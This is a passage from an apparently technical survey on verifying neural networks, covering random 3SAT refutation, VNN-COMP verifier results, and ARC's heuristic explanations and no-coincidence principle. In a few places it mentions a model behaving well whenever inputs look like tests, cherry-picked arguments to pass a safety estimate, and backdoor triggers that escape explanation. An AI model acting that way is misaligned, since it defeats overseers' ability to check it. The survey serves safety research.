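Knowing that most random formulas are unsatisfiable doesn't prove that a particular formula is, since it might be one of the rare exceptions. A refutation algorithm has to be errorless, meaning that it outputs "unsatisfiable" only when that is true. It must do so for most random formulas, and can output "don't know" for the rest. The claim "no assignment satisfies this formula" has the same form as "no input makes this network fail", so the way such an algorithm rules out all 2ⁿ assignments at once is relevant to verifying networks.

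Write +1 for a true literal and −1 for a false one, where a literal is a variable or its negation. For a clause whose literals have values a, b and c, the expression

7/8 + (a + b + c)/8 − (ab + bc + ca)/8 + abc/8

equals 1 if at least one literal is true and 0 if none is. A satisfying assignment therefore makes the sum of these expressions over all clauses equal to m. The sum of the single terms is small in a random formula, because each variable appears about as often negated as not. The sum of the products of pairs can be written as xᵀMx, where x is the list of n values and M is an n × n matrix that records how often two variables appear together with the same or opposite signs. For every assignment, this sum is at most n times the size of M's largest eigenvalue, which a computer can calculate quickly. In a random formula with many more than n clauses, that bound is far below m.

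A satisfying assignment must therefore have abc = +1, meaning an odd number of true literals, in nearly every clause. Proving that no assignment can do this refutes the formula. When there are about n^1.5 clauses, the proof comes from the eigenvalues of a larger matrix built from pairs of clauses that share a variable. *Short Propositional Refutations for Dense Random 3CNF Formulas* (2011) traces this line of work, in which Feige and Ofek reached the n^1.5 bound.

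With fewer clauses, there can still be a short proof that somebody else could show us. Consider the clauses

(x₁ or x₂ or x₃), (x₁ or x₄ or x₅), (x₂ or x₄ or x₆), (x₃ or x₅ or not x₆).

Every variable appears exactly twice, so multiplying all twelve literals cancels the variables and leaves −1 from the single "not". The four products abc therefore cannot all be +1, so every assignment gives at least one of these clauses an even number of true literals. If a witness lists t such inconsistent sets, with no clause in more than d of them, then every assignment gives at least t/d clauses an even number of true literals. If that is more than the eigenvalue bound allows, the formula is unsatisfiable.

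Feige, Kim and Ofek proved in 2006 that almost every random 3SAT formula with n variables and at least about n^1.4 clauses has a polynomial-size witness of unsatisfiability, but their theorem does not provide an efficient way to find one. *Sparser Random 3SAT Refutation Algorithms and the Interpolation Problem* (2013) shows that short enough proofs in certain formal systems would yield an efficient algorithm at this density, but nobody has found such proofs. For 10,000 variables, ignoring constant factors, formulas become unsatisfiable at about 43,000 clauses, short witnesses exist from about 400,000, and an efficient algorithm works from about a million.

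These results are encouraging for verifiers that use advice. If NP and coNP differ, some unsatisfiable formulas have no short witness of unsatisfiability, but typical formulas with enough clauses have one. The check is also sound in the worst case, because no witness can make the verifier certify a satisfiable formula as unsatisfiable. Only the existence of the witness depends on the formula being typical. ARC's no-coincidence conjecture proposes somewhat similar witnesses for circuits. For formulas with between 400,000 and a million clauses, however, witnesses exist but we do not know how to find them. *Witness of unsatisfiability* argues that witnesses exist even at 19n clauses, but says that constructing them would probably be very difficult.

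*Algorithms and Certificates for Boolean CSP Refutation* (Guruswami, Kothari and Manohar, 2021) extends both the efficient algorithm and the short witnesses to partly random formulas, in which an adversary chooses which variables appear together and only the negations are random. This is a promising precedent for networks, whose weights are partly structured and partly accidental, but we have no comparable account of which features of a trained network are random.

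### Which hypotheses survived 2026?

In 2002 Uriel Feige conjectured that efficient refutation is impossible when the number of clauses is a large enough constant times n. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) explains this as meaning, roughly, that no efficient algorithm can tell a random formula from a satisfiable one of the same size. The evidence is mainly that known methods fail. *Many Proof Complexity Generators Inside One Demi-Bits Generator* (2026) notes that sum-of-squares, a powerful family of algorithms, provably needs about n^(k/2) constraints to refute random parity equations with k variables each. For three variables this matches the n^1.5 above. The lower bound does not apply to other algorithms or to witnesses that someone supplies.

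Feige's conjecture is still open, but a quantum version of it is false. In *Strong Refutation for Random Quantum 3-SAT at Constant Density*, Chan and Xu (2026), with AI assistance on the technical details, found an efficient classical algorithm that refutes random quantum 3-SAT. The algorithm relies on quantum constraints not commuting, which has no counterpart in ordinary formulas.

A better-known worst-case conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, also turned out to be false. It held that 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c > 0. OpenAI and Anthropic models refuted it in October 2026. Aaronson (2026), in *Podcast about the Topic*, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as roughly exp(n/√(log n)), which is only slightly faster than exponential. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, point out that a weaker hypothesis,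 which rules out running times such as 2^(n^0.99), remains plausible. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) calculates that algorithms of Anthropic's type gain nothing on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables. For verification, the main lesson is that a hardness conjecture can be false even if people have believed it for decades.

### When random instances are as hard as any

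For some problems, typical instances are as hard as the worst ones. One example is LWE, the problem of noisy linear equations from the previous section. The task is to find a secret list of numbers s from many pairs (a, b), where a is a random list, b = a·s + e modulo q, and e is a small error. An algorithm that works for only a small fraction of secrets can be used to find any secret. Suppose it succeeds for one secret in a thousand. Given equations with any secret s, we can choose a random list t and replace each b with b + a·t. The new equations have the same errors, but their secret is s + t, which is uniformly random. The algorithm therefore has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding s + t, and subtracting t then gives s. We can check each result against the original equations, so after several thousand attempts with new choices of t, we will almost certainly have found s.

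This result still averages over the random lists a. In 1996 Miklós Ajtai found a much stronger connection between worst-case and average-case hardness, for the problem of finding a short, nonzero list of integers z such that Az = 0 modulo q, where A is a random matrix. He proved that an algorithm that succeeds on a noticeable fraction of random matrices could be used to find fairly short vectors in every lattice. The reduction takes an arbitrary lattice and adds enough random noise to hide its structure, so the algorithm receives a uniformly random matrix. In 2005 Oded Regev proved a similar result for LWE, using a reduction that runs on a quantum computer.

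These theorems do not show that random lattice problems are as hard as NP-complete ones. Aaronson (2026), in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, reports that an OpenAI model proved that approximating the closest vector in a lattice is hard even within some polynomial factor. But Ajtai's and Regev's reductions involve larger factors, at which the problems are in both NP and coNP and so are unlikely to be NP-complete.

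Random weights do not necessarily make a network easy to deal with either. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks with Natural Weights* (Daniely and Vardi, 2020) studies learning, where an algorithm sees only examples of a hidden network's inputs and outputs and must predict its output on new inputs. Earlier hardness proofs used specially chosen weights, but Daniely and Vardi showed that most networks are hard to learn under several natural weight distributions, including the normal distribution. So no property that nearly all random networks have can make learning easy in general.

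Proofs of this kind often start from the difficulty of refuting random formulas. They turn a formula's clauses into labelled examples, so that a satisfying assignment would give a network that fits all of them. The labels from a random formula, however, are effectively coin flips. A successful learner would therefore do better than chance only on the satisfiable formula, which would distinguish it from the random one.

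Hardness of learning differs from hardness of verification, because a verifier can read the weights. Daniely and Vardi's result is also average-case over weights but worst-case over input distributions, and people routinely train useful networks on real data. Still, the result shows that random-looking instances are not necessarily easy.

### What solvers and verifiers manage in practice

SAT solvers do well on formulas from hardware and software, but they can fail on random unsatisfiable formulas near the threshold with around a thousand variables. Theorists have proposed various kinds of structure to explain the success on industrial formulas, but none of the explanations is as convincing as Spielman and Teng's for the simplex method. Even a successful proof that something doesn't exist can take a great deal of computation. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026) reports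 that in March 2003 a researcher found a tour of 24,978 places in Sweden. Proving that no shorter tour existed took another fourteen months and the equivalent of about 85 years on one processor.

For neural networks, the best evidence comes from an annual competition, described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). Each instance consists of a network, a set of permitted inputs, a condition on the outputs and a time limit. A tool must prove that the condition holds for every permitted input or find a counterexample. The networks range from about 100 parameters to 138 million, and the properties come from areas such as image classification, aircraft collision avoidance and power grids.

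The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, or 94%. It produced proofs for 1,982 and counterexamples for 1,182. Almost a third of the instances concern two text classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters. α,β-CROWN solved all of these instances and 91% of the rest. It also solved all 186 problems about ACAS Xu within a limit of about two minutes each, whereas the original tool needed days for some and never finished others. A team at Stony Brook University took second place with a program it wrote in two months using Anthropic's Claude Code.

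The winning tool first calculates bounds on every neuron over the whole set of inputs. A ReLU whose input is always positive or always negative on that set is stable and acts as a linear function. Only unstable ReLUs make the problem hard, and the tool splits the problem into cases for only as many of them as it needs to. A small set of inputs leaves most ReLUs stable, so the exponential number of activation patterns from the previous section is often irrelevant.

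Stability depends on the network's form as well as the function it computes. For instance, if z is always positive, we can replace ReLU(z) with ReLU(z − k) − ReLU(k − z) + k without changing the output, and both new ReLUs are unstable if z is sometimes above k and sometimes below it. One benchmark uses rewritten networks of this general type to make proofs harder, but the two best tools still solved all 120 of its instances. Another benchmark encodes random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables as ReLU networks, much as the previous section did, and four tools solved all 100 instances. It is meant to catch bugs, and formulas of this size are easy for a SAT solver.

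Larger or more complicated networks are harder to verify. On two vision transformers with at most three layers and 76,000 parameters, the winner proved 123 of 200 properties. A tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200, but the benchmark's designers had removed most instances with counterexamples, so the benchmark is poor at exposing false proofs. Tools have to supply their counterexamples, and the organizers check these by running the network, but they have no comparable check for a claim that no counterexample exists. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that another program can check. Even a correct proof usually assumes exact arithmetic, while the deployed network rounds its numbers.

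### Training networks to be verifiable

Developers can also change the distribution of networks through certified training, which adds the verifier's bounds to the training objective so that gradient descent tightens the bounds as well as improving the predictions. In the competition's examples, a network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories, classifies 83.5% of test images correctly. For 66.0% of test images, a verifier can also prove that changing each pixel's colour values by up to 2/255 would not alter the answer. For changes of up to 8/255, the best available training gives about 57% accuracy, with proofs for about 35% of test images. Ordinary training achieves well over 95% accuracy but offers no such proofs.

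Some of these networks remain hard to check. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN timed out on 5% of 60,000 checks, and on 14% for one of the wider networks. Wider networks can be more accurate but have fewer provable answers. This suggests that scale may not automatically make networks easier to verify, although six small networks are not much evidence.

### Why local robustness is far from a claim about goals

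Most of the image benchmarks check local robustness, which means that the network's answer stays the same throughout a small box around one known input. The guarantee is worst-case within each box, but the reported score is an average over a test set. A provable accuracy of 66% means that, for 66% of the sampled images, the network has been proven to give the correct answer throughout the box. The guarantee does not cover inputs outside the boxes, such as a picture of a new kind or a message containing the factors of RSA-2048.

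The difficulty is clearer with text. The competition's text classifiers receive each sentence as a list of 30 numbers, and each box contains a sentence together with some automatically generated paraphrases. The winner found counterexamples in 662 of the 1,080 boxes. But a box only roughly approximates the set of sentences with the same meaning, so a counterexample may be a point that corresponds to no sentence, and a paraphrase that nobody generated may lie outside the box.

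Tools can sometimes prove a property over a range of situations. In one benchmark, they must determine whether a safety certificate for a controller is valid in every state of a bounded region, and the best tools settled all twelve instances. But those systems have only two to six state variables, and someone could write the safety condition as a pair of inequalities.

A claim about a model's goals has neither advantage. It concerns how the model would act in many unfamiliar situations, including ones where it has reason to believe nobody is checking. Two models with different goals could give the same answers throughout every box anyone has tested. To express even the simpler claim about our engineering assistant in the competition's format, somebody would have to write the catastrophe detector C as a network, attach it to M, and bound the combined output over every possible project description.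 The proof would still cover only what C classifies as a catastrophe.

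## What is a heuristic explanation, and how does it differ from a proof?

A verification tool such as α,β-CROWN has to rule out every way a property could fail. Mathematicians often make good estimates without doing this, by assuming that quantities are unrelated until they find a connection. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) try to make this reasoning precise enough for an algorithm to use.

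### Counting twin primes

Christiano and his co-authors begin with the number of twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. By the prime number theorem, a random number x below N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm, and so is x + 2. The probability that both are prime is extremely hard to calculate, but if we presume that the two events are independent, we can multiply their probabilities to get about 1/ln²N, and so about N/ln²N pairs below N. More generally, when we know nothing about how X and Y are related, we estimate the average of XY as the average of X times the average of Y. They call this rule the presumption of independence and credit the mathematician Terence Tao with stating it earlier in much the same form.

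The events are in fact related, through small divisors. Two unrelated numbers are both odd a quarter of the time, but x + 2 is odd whenever x is, so x and x + 2 are both odd half the time. This doubles the estimate. Two unrelated numbers both avoid being multiples of 3 with probability 4/9, whereas x and x + 2 both avoid it with probability only 1/3, so we multiply by 3/4. For any odd prime p the factor is

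(1 − 2/p)/(1 − 1/p)²,

which is 15/16 for p = 5 and 35/36 for p = 7. All the factors together multiply the first estimate by about 1.32. Hardy and Littlewood conjectured that no further correction matters in the long run, and counts of actual twin primes agree with them.

The corrected estimate can still be wrong by chance. It gives about 1.6 pairs between 10,000 and 10,100, but there are four, and a count that high would occur by chance about 7% of the time. An unnoticed connection would cause a more serious error. Suppose we were counting pairs of primes that differ by 1. The presumption of independence again gives N/ln²N pairs, and it implies with probability 1 that there are infinitely many. But one of x and x + 1 is always even, so the correction factor for p = 2 is zero, and the only such pair is 2 and 3. The "probability 1" accounted for chance but not for the possibility of finding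 such a connection. Arguments of this type are defeasible, meaning that a later argument can overturn the conclusion.

The same reasoning works on computations. For example, we can estimate the probability that some 256-bit input makes SHA-256 output all zeros. SHA-256 is a standard hash function, a circuit that scrambles its input into 256 output bits. If we presume that the inputs to each operation in the circuit are independent, the output bits look like coin flips, so each of the 2²⁵⁶ inputs has a 2⁻²⁵⁶ chance of producing all zeros. The probability that at least one does is then about 1 − 1/e, or 63%. Christiano and colleagues estimated that they could find a convincing argument of this kind for more than three quarters of the unsolved problems in number theory that Wikipedia lists, but they were judging their own arguments and warn readers not to take the number too seriously.

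### An estimator that takes arguments

A proof checker takes a statement and a purported proof, and outputs "true", "false" or "don't know". A heuristic estimator, written G, takes an expression Y for some number and a set Π of arguments π₁, …, πₙ, and always outputs a best guess G(Y | Π). G does not search for arguments itself, so the quality of its guess depends on the ones it is given. It must accept several at once because one argument may correct another, whereas a single valid proof is enough to establish a statement.

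The 2022 paper lists six properties that G should have. G should return a constant unchanged, and it should be linear, as averages are:

G(aX + bY | Π) = a·G(X | Π) + b·G(Y | Π).

The estimator G should respect proofs. Anyone with a proof that Y ≥ 0 should be able to turn it into an argument that keeps the estimate of Y from going below zero, whatever other arguments G receives. Repeating or reordering the arguments, or adding an irrelevant one, should not change the estimate. If no argument gives a reason to think that X and Y are related, G(XY | Π) should equal G(X | Π)·G(Y | Π). The requirements about irrelevant arguments and unrelated quantities are informal, since nobody has defined "irrelevant" or "related" in general.

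Obvious candidates for G fail quickly. One outputs the midpoint of the bounds people have proved. Let A and B be complicated expressions that each equal 0 or 1, about which nobody can prove anything more. The midpoint rule gives 1/2 for each of the products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). Exactly one of these products equals 1 and the rest equal 0, so they add up to 1, but the estimates add up to 2. Treating A and B as independent fair coin flips gives 1/4 for each product, so the estimates correctly add up to 1.

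Another candidate treats every gate in a circuit as independent of the others. For example, suppose a circuit outputs 1 when exactly one of "a and b" and "a and c" is true, where a, b and c are random bits. Each of the two is true a quarter of the time, so presuming independence gives 2 × 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/8. Adding the argument that both depend on a corrects this. If a is 0, neither is true, and if a is 1, exactly one is true half the time, so the new estimate is 1/4, which is exact.

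It is much harder to say what G should do with partial information about many quantities. Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, and G has been given arguments showing that X and Y have correlation 0.9, as do Y and Z, but no argument about X and Z together. If G treats X and Z as uncorrelated, it estimates the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² as −1.2, although a square cannot be negative. Assuming a correlation of 0.81 between X and Z, the product of the other two correlations, gives a sensible estimate of 0.42. This method works for three variables, but Christiano and his co-authors knew of no efficient method for more complicated relationships, nor of any estimator with all six properties.

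Eric Neyman's doctoral thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), notes that mathematicians use heuristic arguments in many fields but have hardly tried to formalize the rules for them. Neyman found an estimator for Boolean circuits that is linear and respects proofs. However, uninformative arguments change its estimates, so an estimator can have both properties and still be unreasonable.

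### Valid arguments can mislead

No reasonable estimator G can guarantee that each new argument will bring its estimate closer to the truth. Let Y be the sum of 100 terms, each +1 or −1. Given no information about the terms, G estimates Y as 0. A proof that the first term is +1 should raise the estimate to 1. If the true sum is −10, the estimate is now worse, even though the proof is valid and G used it correctly.

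This sort of bad luck should even out if people look for arguments impartially. The greater danger is cherry-picking. Suppose 50 of the terms are +1 and 50 are −1, and somebody submits proofs of only the 50 positive values. G's estimate rises to 50, while the true sum is 0. A proof checker does not have this weakness, because no selection of valid proofs can establish something false. But if we used an estimator to judge our engineering assistant's failure rate, a developer who wanted the model to pass could submit only the arguments that lower the estimate.

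*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) considers two responses to cherry-picked arguments. G itself might have to detect the cherry-picking, or G might take the arguments at face value while a separate measure rates their quality as poor. The 2022 paper set a demanding standard for cases like the twin primes, where any large revision to the estimate would astonish experts. In such cases, some argument should fix the estimate so firmly that even a set of deliberately misleading further arguments barely changes it.

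### Errors that nobody could have predicted

The 2024 paper also proposed a new property for G, that its estimates should not move in a predictable direction. Let Y be the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Before calculating any of them, we would guess an average of 4.5 for each digit and 90 for the sum. The sixth digit of √101 is 5, which raises the estimate to 90.5, and that of √102 is 4, which returns it to 90. After all twenty calculations, the estimate reaches the true value, 78. If we could tell in advance which way the next digit would move the estimate, we should already have moved it that way.

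The authors call this the principle of unpredictable errors. Their simplest formal version, iterated estimation, requires that

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′)

whenever Π′ is a subset of Π. On the left, G uses the smaller set of arguments to estimate what its own estimate would be with the larger set, and the answer should be its present estimate. A related condition, error orthogonality, requires that G's error on Y be uncorrelated with any other estimate G makes from the same arguments or some of them, where G itself does the estimating of the correlation.

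Both conditions have a loophole. G could detect expressions that contain G and output the required answer as a special case, without giving more sensible outputs for other expressions. The conditions also help little in designing G, because even the simplest consequence of either one involves G's own code.

The authors therefore tried replacing the outer G with a real average over some distribution D of expressions. An estimator is "accurate" with respect to an easily computed quantity X if

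E[(Y − G(Y | Π))·X] = 0,

where Y is drawn from D. Taking X = 1 means that the errors average to zero. For other choices of X, the condition means that adding a multiple of X to the estimate would not improve it on average. This version no longer refers to G's opinion of itself, and someone can test it on examples.

They rejected it after two case studies. In one, Y is the average product of n normally distributed variables, which equals a sum over all the ways of pairing the variables up. Two arguments might each supply part of this sum. Finding the best linear combination of the two parts requires counting the pairings they share, which is at least as hard as counting the satisfying assignments of a logical formula. They conjecture that no efficient non-linear combination exists, but have not proved it.

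The other case study concerns the permanent of a matrix, the sum of all products that take one entry from each row and each column. Different presumptions of independence give estimates based on the row sums, the column sums or the sum of the whole matrix. Linear regression merges the three into an accurate estimate, but it does so by subtracting a multiple of the whole-matrix estimate, which can make the result negative. For a 3 × 3 matrix with a single 1 and eight zeros, the row and column estimates are both zero, as is the true permanent, but the whole-matrix estimate is slightly positive, so the merged estimate is negative. A matrix with no negative entries can't have a negative permanent. Multiplying the row and column estimates and dividing by the whole-matrix estimate is a natural alternative that avoids this problem, but it isn't accurate in the required sense.

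The choice of D bothered ARC's researchers most. They wanted G to give a best guess based on a state of knowledge, and such a guess should not depend on an arbitrary distribution of other problems. They did not find a formal version of the principle that satisfied them. ARC has since made more progress by accepting a distribution, as in its theorems about networks with random weights. The objection to an arbitrary D then applies to those theorems too, and it is serious if trained networks do not resemble draws from D.

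### Dividing by m or by 2³⁰

Sampling also produces a best guess, so it counts as a heuristic estimator under the definition above. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to exclude it, and calls the estimators it wants to keep "mechanistic". Michael Winer of ARC explains the difference with the Liouville function λ(i), which is +1 if i has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. For example, λ(12) = −1 because 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three prime factors. The task is to estimate the average of λ(i) over all i up to 2³⁰, about a billion, after checking only m of them.

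To sample, we add up the m checked values and divide by m, which assumes that the unchecked values resemble the checked ones. The mechanistic estimate instead starts at zero, based on two heuristic assumptions: that λ is +1 about half the time and that its values at different numbers are unrelated. Each checked value then replaces one zero in a sum of 2³⁰ terms without changing the guess for any other term, so we add up the same m values but divide by 2³⁰.

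Suppose m is 1,000 and the values add up to −14, as they do for the numbers from 1 to 1,000. Dividing by m gives −0.014, and dividing by 2³⁰ gives about −0.00000001. If the unchecked values behave like coin flips, their average is typically about 0.00003 in size, and so is the error of the mechanistic estimate. A random sample of 1,000 has a typical error of about 0.03, a thousand times larger.

The advantage depends on the two assumptions. If λ were +1 for 60% of numbers, the true average would be 0.2. Sampling would estimate this to within about 0.03. The mechanistic estimate would stay near zero, no matter which thousand numbers we checked, until someone supplied an argument for the imbalance. In this example the assumptions hold up well. Mathematicians have proved that λ averages to zero, and the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how the primes are distributed, implies that the sum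 of the first n values grows barely faster than √n, much as it would for coin flips.

Randomness doesn't distinguish the two methods. Winer allows a mechanistic estimator to choose at random which numbers to check, and Christiano and colleagues point out that one could run a circuit on a fixed list of random-looking inputs and average the results. This procedure is deterministic, but it still estimates the unseen outputs from the seen ones. It would give the same answer even if the circuit were obfuscated, so it doesn't explain why the circuit behaves as it does.

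ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but usually explains it as a ban on assuming that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The ban applies to the parts of a network as well as the whole. If two neurons are correlated on 100 inputs, for example, a mechanistic estimate can't assume that they are correlated in general. The rule is this strict because a model could behave well whenever an input looks like a test. Training has shaped the weights to look good to us, and possibly to fool us, so ARC does not want to trust good behaviour on a sample. Winer is willing to use samples to estimate how often people ask a chatbot for help with homework, because the users haven't been optimized in that way.

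### Proofs about a network that finds the largest number

ARC also helped fund an attempt to do the same job with proofs. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random seed, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. A transformer is the type of network behind modern language models, and its characteristic operation, attention, determines how much weight each part of the input gets. The 151 models each had one layer and no MLP, and their average accuracy over all 64⁴ inputs (about 17 million) was 99.92%.

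The researchers examined the weights to work out how the networks solve the task. The attention a number receives increases by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up in its size, and the network copies the number that receives the most attention. The researchers used this understanding to devise 102 strategies for proving a lower bound on a network's accuracy. Each strategy has a program that calculates the bound from the weights and a mathematical argument that the bound never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The length of a proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

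| Strategy | Operations | Average proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check only lists with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use the full account of how attention and copying work | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The middle strategy relies on a theorem that if a network with this architecture gets certain simpler versions of a list right, it also gets the list itself right. This strategy needs about four million times fewer operations than brute force, and its bound is less than five percentage points lower. The shortest proofs do less checking because they treat many small numbers together and assume the worst about them. Several of these proofs give bounds close to zero without extra tricks that use knowledge of the network.

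The guarantee is worst-case in the weights because the bound is valid for any network of this shape, but it is average-case in the inputs because accuracy is an average over them. Only the bound's usefulness depends on the network being a typical trained one. Among proofs of similar length, the bound tended to be tighter for networks that fitted the researchers' simplified description more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations that come from elsewhere, with tight bounds as a sign of accuracy and short proofs as a sign of simplicity.

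The gap between 99.9% and 70.2% comes largely from noise. The matrix that controls attention is a product of several others, each of which is a very simple matrix plus small leftovers without apparent structure. When Gross and colleagues simplified each factor separately, they had to assume that the leftovers combined in the most damaging way possible. The resulting bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error and made the accuracy bound trivial. They knew of no way to show that the leftovers don't reinforce one another except to multiply out the matrices, which is the work they were trying to avoid. A hundred unrelated errors of size 1 typically add up to about 10, but a proof has to allow for 100 unless it can rule out that they all have the same sign. With more layers, the errors would have more chances to compound.

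The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* concludes from this work that proof is too strict a standard for large networks. A proof has to establish that the noise contains no harmful structure, and a lack of structure is notoriously hard to prove. For example, mathematicians expect a tenth of the decimal digits of π to be zeros because they see no reason for any other proportion, but that is not a proof. A heuristic explanation assumes a lack of structure by default and revises the estimate when somebody points structure out. ARC's Gabriel Wu wrote one for the same transformers, broadly following the middle strategy but approximating the error terms instead of bounding them. The estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds did, but unlike those bounds, they can be either too high or too low.

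### Counting surprise in bits

We can judge how much someone has understood from the length of their proof and the tightness of its bound. Heuristic explanations need a different measure, because a short argument can give an exact answer by luck. ARC proposes surprise accounting, which adds the surprise in the explanation itself to the surprise that remains in the phenomenon given the explanation. The first is roughly the number of times something in the explanation worked out for no apparent reason. Both surprises are measured in bits. An event with probability p has log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a fair coin landing heads has one bit.

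ARC gives the example of a circuit with eight input bits. Its upper half combines the inputs through seven AND and OR gates, with NOT gates scattered among them. The lower half has the same shape and takes the same inputs, and a final OR gate joins the two halves. The circuit looks random, but it outputs "true" on every input anyone tries, which calls for an explanation.

With no explanation at all, each of the 2⁸ = 256 possible inputs could have produced "true" or "false", so the surprise is 256 bits. A simple partial explanation is that the last gate is an OR, which outputs "true" three quarters of the time on random inputs. This explanation adds 1 bit, since the gate could have been an AND. The remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(4/3) ≈ 106.25 bits, so the total falls to 107.25 bits.

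The NOT gates also follow a pattern. At the eight places where inputs enter, a NOT gate appears in one half exactly when it is absent from the other, and at the seven later places the halves match. This makes the two halves slightly anticorrelated and raises the probability of "true" to about 78%. But describing the pattern takes 15 bits, one for each place, which is almost as much as it explains on its own, so the total hardly changes, at 107.17.

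It becomes useful when combined with a third observation, that wherever the upper half has an AND gate, the lower half has an OR gate, and vice versa. "Not (a and b)" is the same as "(not a) or (not b)", so the lower half computes the negation of the upper half. One of the two is always true, so the final OR gate always outputs "true". The third observation takes 7 more bits, for a total of 23, and leaves no surprise in the behaviour.

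The designer had chosen the upper half at random, made the lower half its negation, and joined them with an OR gate. This fixed exactly 23 binary choices that were otherwise free. ARC suggests deciding when to stop looking for a better explanation by comparing the total surprise with the amount of optimization that went into producing the phenomenon. If the two are equal, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. For a trained network, the optimization is the training process, and measuring it in bits is far harder than counting gates.

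The best explanation in this example is a proof, but surprise accounting does not require one. If the circuit were a good hash function, the best explanation would probably treat its outputs as random. A network that had memorized a list of unrelated facts might have no better explanation than a lookup table. The method also penalizes cherry-picked arguments to some extent, because each separate calculation adds to the argument's own surprise. Christiano and colleagues note that this would help a search find good arguments but would not stop bad ones from skewing G's estimates.

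### What can an argument certify if it can be overturned?

The main objection to heuristic explanations is that they certify nothing. A safety engineer wants to know that the assistant's failure rate is below one in a billion, but G produces only an estimate that a new argument could change, with no indication of how likely that is.

Fermat's equation a³ + b³ = c³ shows how large a revision can be. The presumption of independence implies that the equation has infinitely many solutions in positive integers, but that they are very sparse, with about three expected among numbers up to a million. A search finds none, which would happen by chance about 5% of the time. Mathematicians later found that every large solution must come from a smaller one by a particular formula. Since there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the probability of a solution drops from 1 to 0. The same heuristic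 did well on a similar equation. Euler conjectured in 1769 that three fourth powers never add up to a fourth power. The presumption of independence predicts rare solutions, and Noam Elkies found one in 1988.

ARC accepts that its estimates are open to revision. It hopes to make a conclusion robust by searching for structure thoroughly enough, whereas a proof would have to allow for every structure that might exist. Winer adds that ARC accepts that some heuristic arguments may be wrong, but claims that when one fails, a better argument exists that explains the failure, as the formula for large solutions does for Fermat's equation. This claim is a version of the mathematician Timothy Gowers's no-coincidence principle.

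The reply gives up the kind of certification that VNN-COMP's tools aim for. Whether it offers an adequate substitute depends on the search for structure. If a network contains harmful structure that nobody has found, G by default treats it as absent, and the estimate has the same apparent confidence as it would for a safe network. An explanation that leaves a lot of surprise unaccounted for would be a warning sign, but only if the hidden structure affects the behaviour being explained. A trigger that never fires on the training data contributes nothing to the model's good performance there, so someone could explain that performance completely and still miss the trigger. ARC's answer is to build the explanation alongside the model during training, so that it also accounts for how the weights arose, including any backdoors.

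## Does every surprising regularity in a computation have an explanation?

Heuristic explanations can help with verification only if they exist. A network might behave well on every input for no reason that anyone could state briefly, and then even a perfect search for structure would find nothing. ARC's researchers think this essentially never happens. They base this view on Gowers's no-coincidence principle, which he proposed while trying to explain why mathematicians believe unproved statements.

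### The digits of π

Most mathematicians believe that π is normal, meaning that every string of digits appears in its decimal expansion as often as it would in a random sequence. The string 137, for example, should appear at a thousandth of the positions. Nobody is close to a proof. Gowers (2023) points out in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?* that nobody has even ruled out that all the digits from some point on are 0 or 1.

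Gowers argues for believing that π is normal despite the lack of a proof. If π were not normal, there would have to be a reason for the bias, and almost every reason he can imagine would produce a bias that was obvious within the first million digits. Computers have calculated 62.8 trillion digits, and no bias has appeared. The claim that a bias would need a reason relies on the no-coincidence principle, which says that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. Gowers bases this principle on long experience and does not try to prove it. In his view, calling a statement "almost certainly true" means estimating how likely it is that a reason for the opposite exists.

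The number e^(π√163) is a good test of both steps. It equals 262537412640768743.99999999999925…, which is within a trillionth of a whole number. Number theory explains this with a series for the number that begins 640320³ + 744 and whose remaining terms are all tiny. This supports the first step but poses a problem for the second, because the pattern holds for twelve decimal places and then stops. Gowers replies that π would need the opposite, a pattern that starts only after trillions of digits, and that it is very hard to imagine an explanation for that.

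The reason for a coincidence doesn't have to be a proof. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) gives the example of Chebyshev's bias. Every prime except 2 leaves a remainder of 1 or 3 when divided by 4. The two kinds are equally common in the long run, but as you count upward, the primes with remainder 3 are nearly always slightly ahead. Below 100, there are 13 primes with remainder 3 and 11 with remainder 1, and the remainder-3 primes first fall behind at 26,861. The heuristic explanation is that the remainders split evenly only if you also count the squares of primes, each as half a prime. The square of an odd number always leaves remainder 1, so primes with remainder 1 have to be a little scarcer. Mathematicians have turned this into a proof only by assuming forms of the Riemann hypothesis stronger than the original.

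Gowers applies the principle only to statements that are "sufficiently natural", since anyone can construct an artificial statement around a chance event. He discusses at length what makes a statement natural but gives no exact definition. ARC wanted a version precise enough to be true or false, so it used counting instead of naturalness to decide which coincidences are outrageous.

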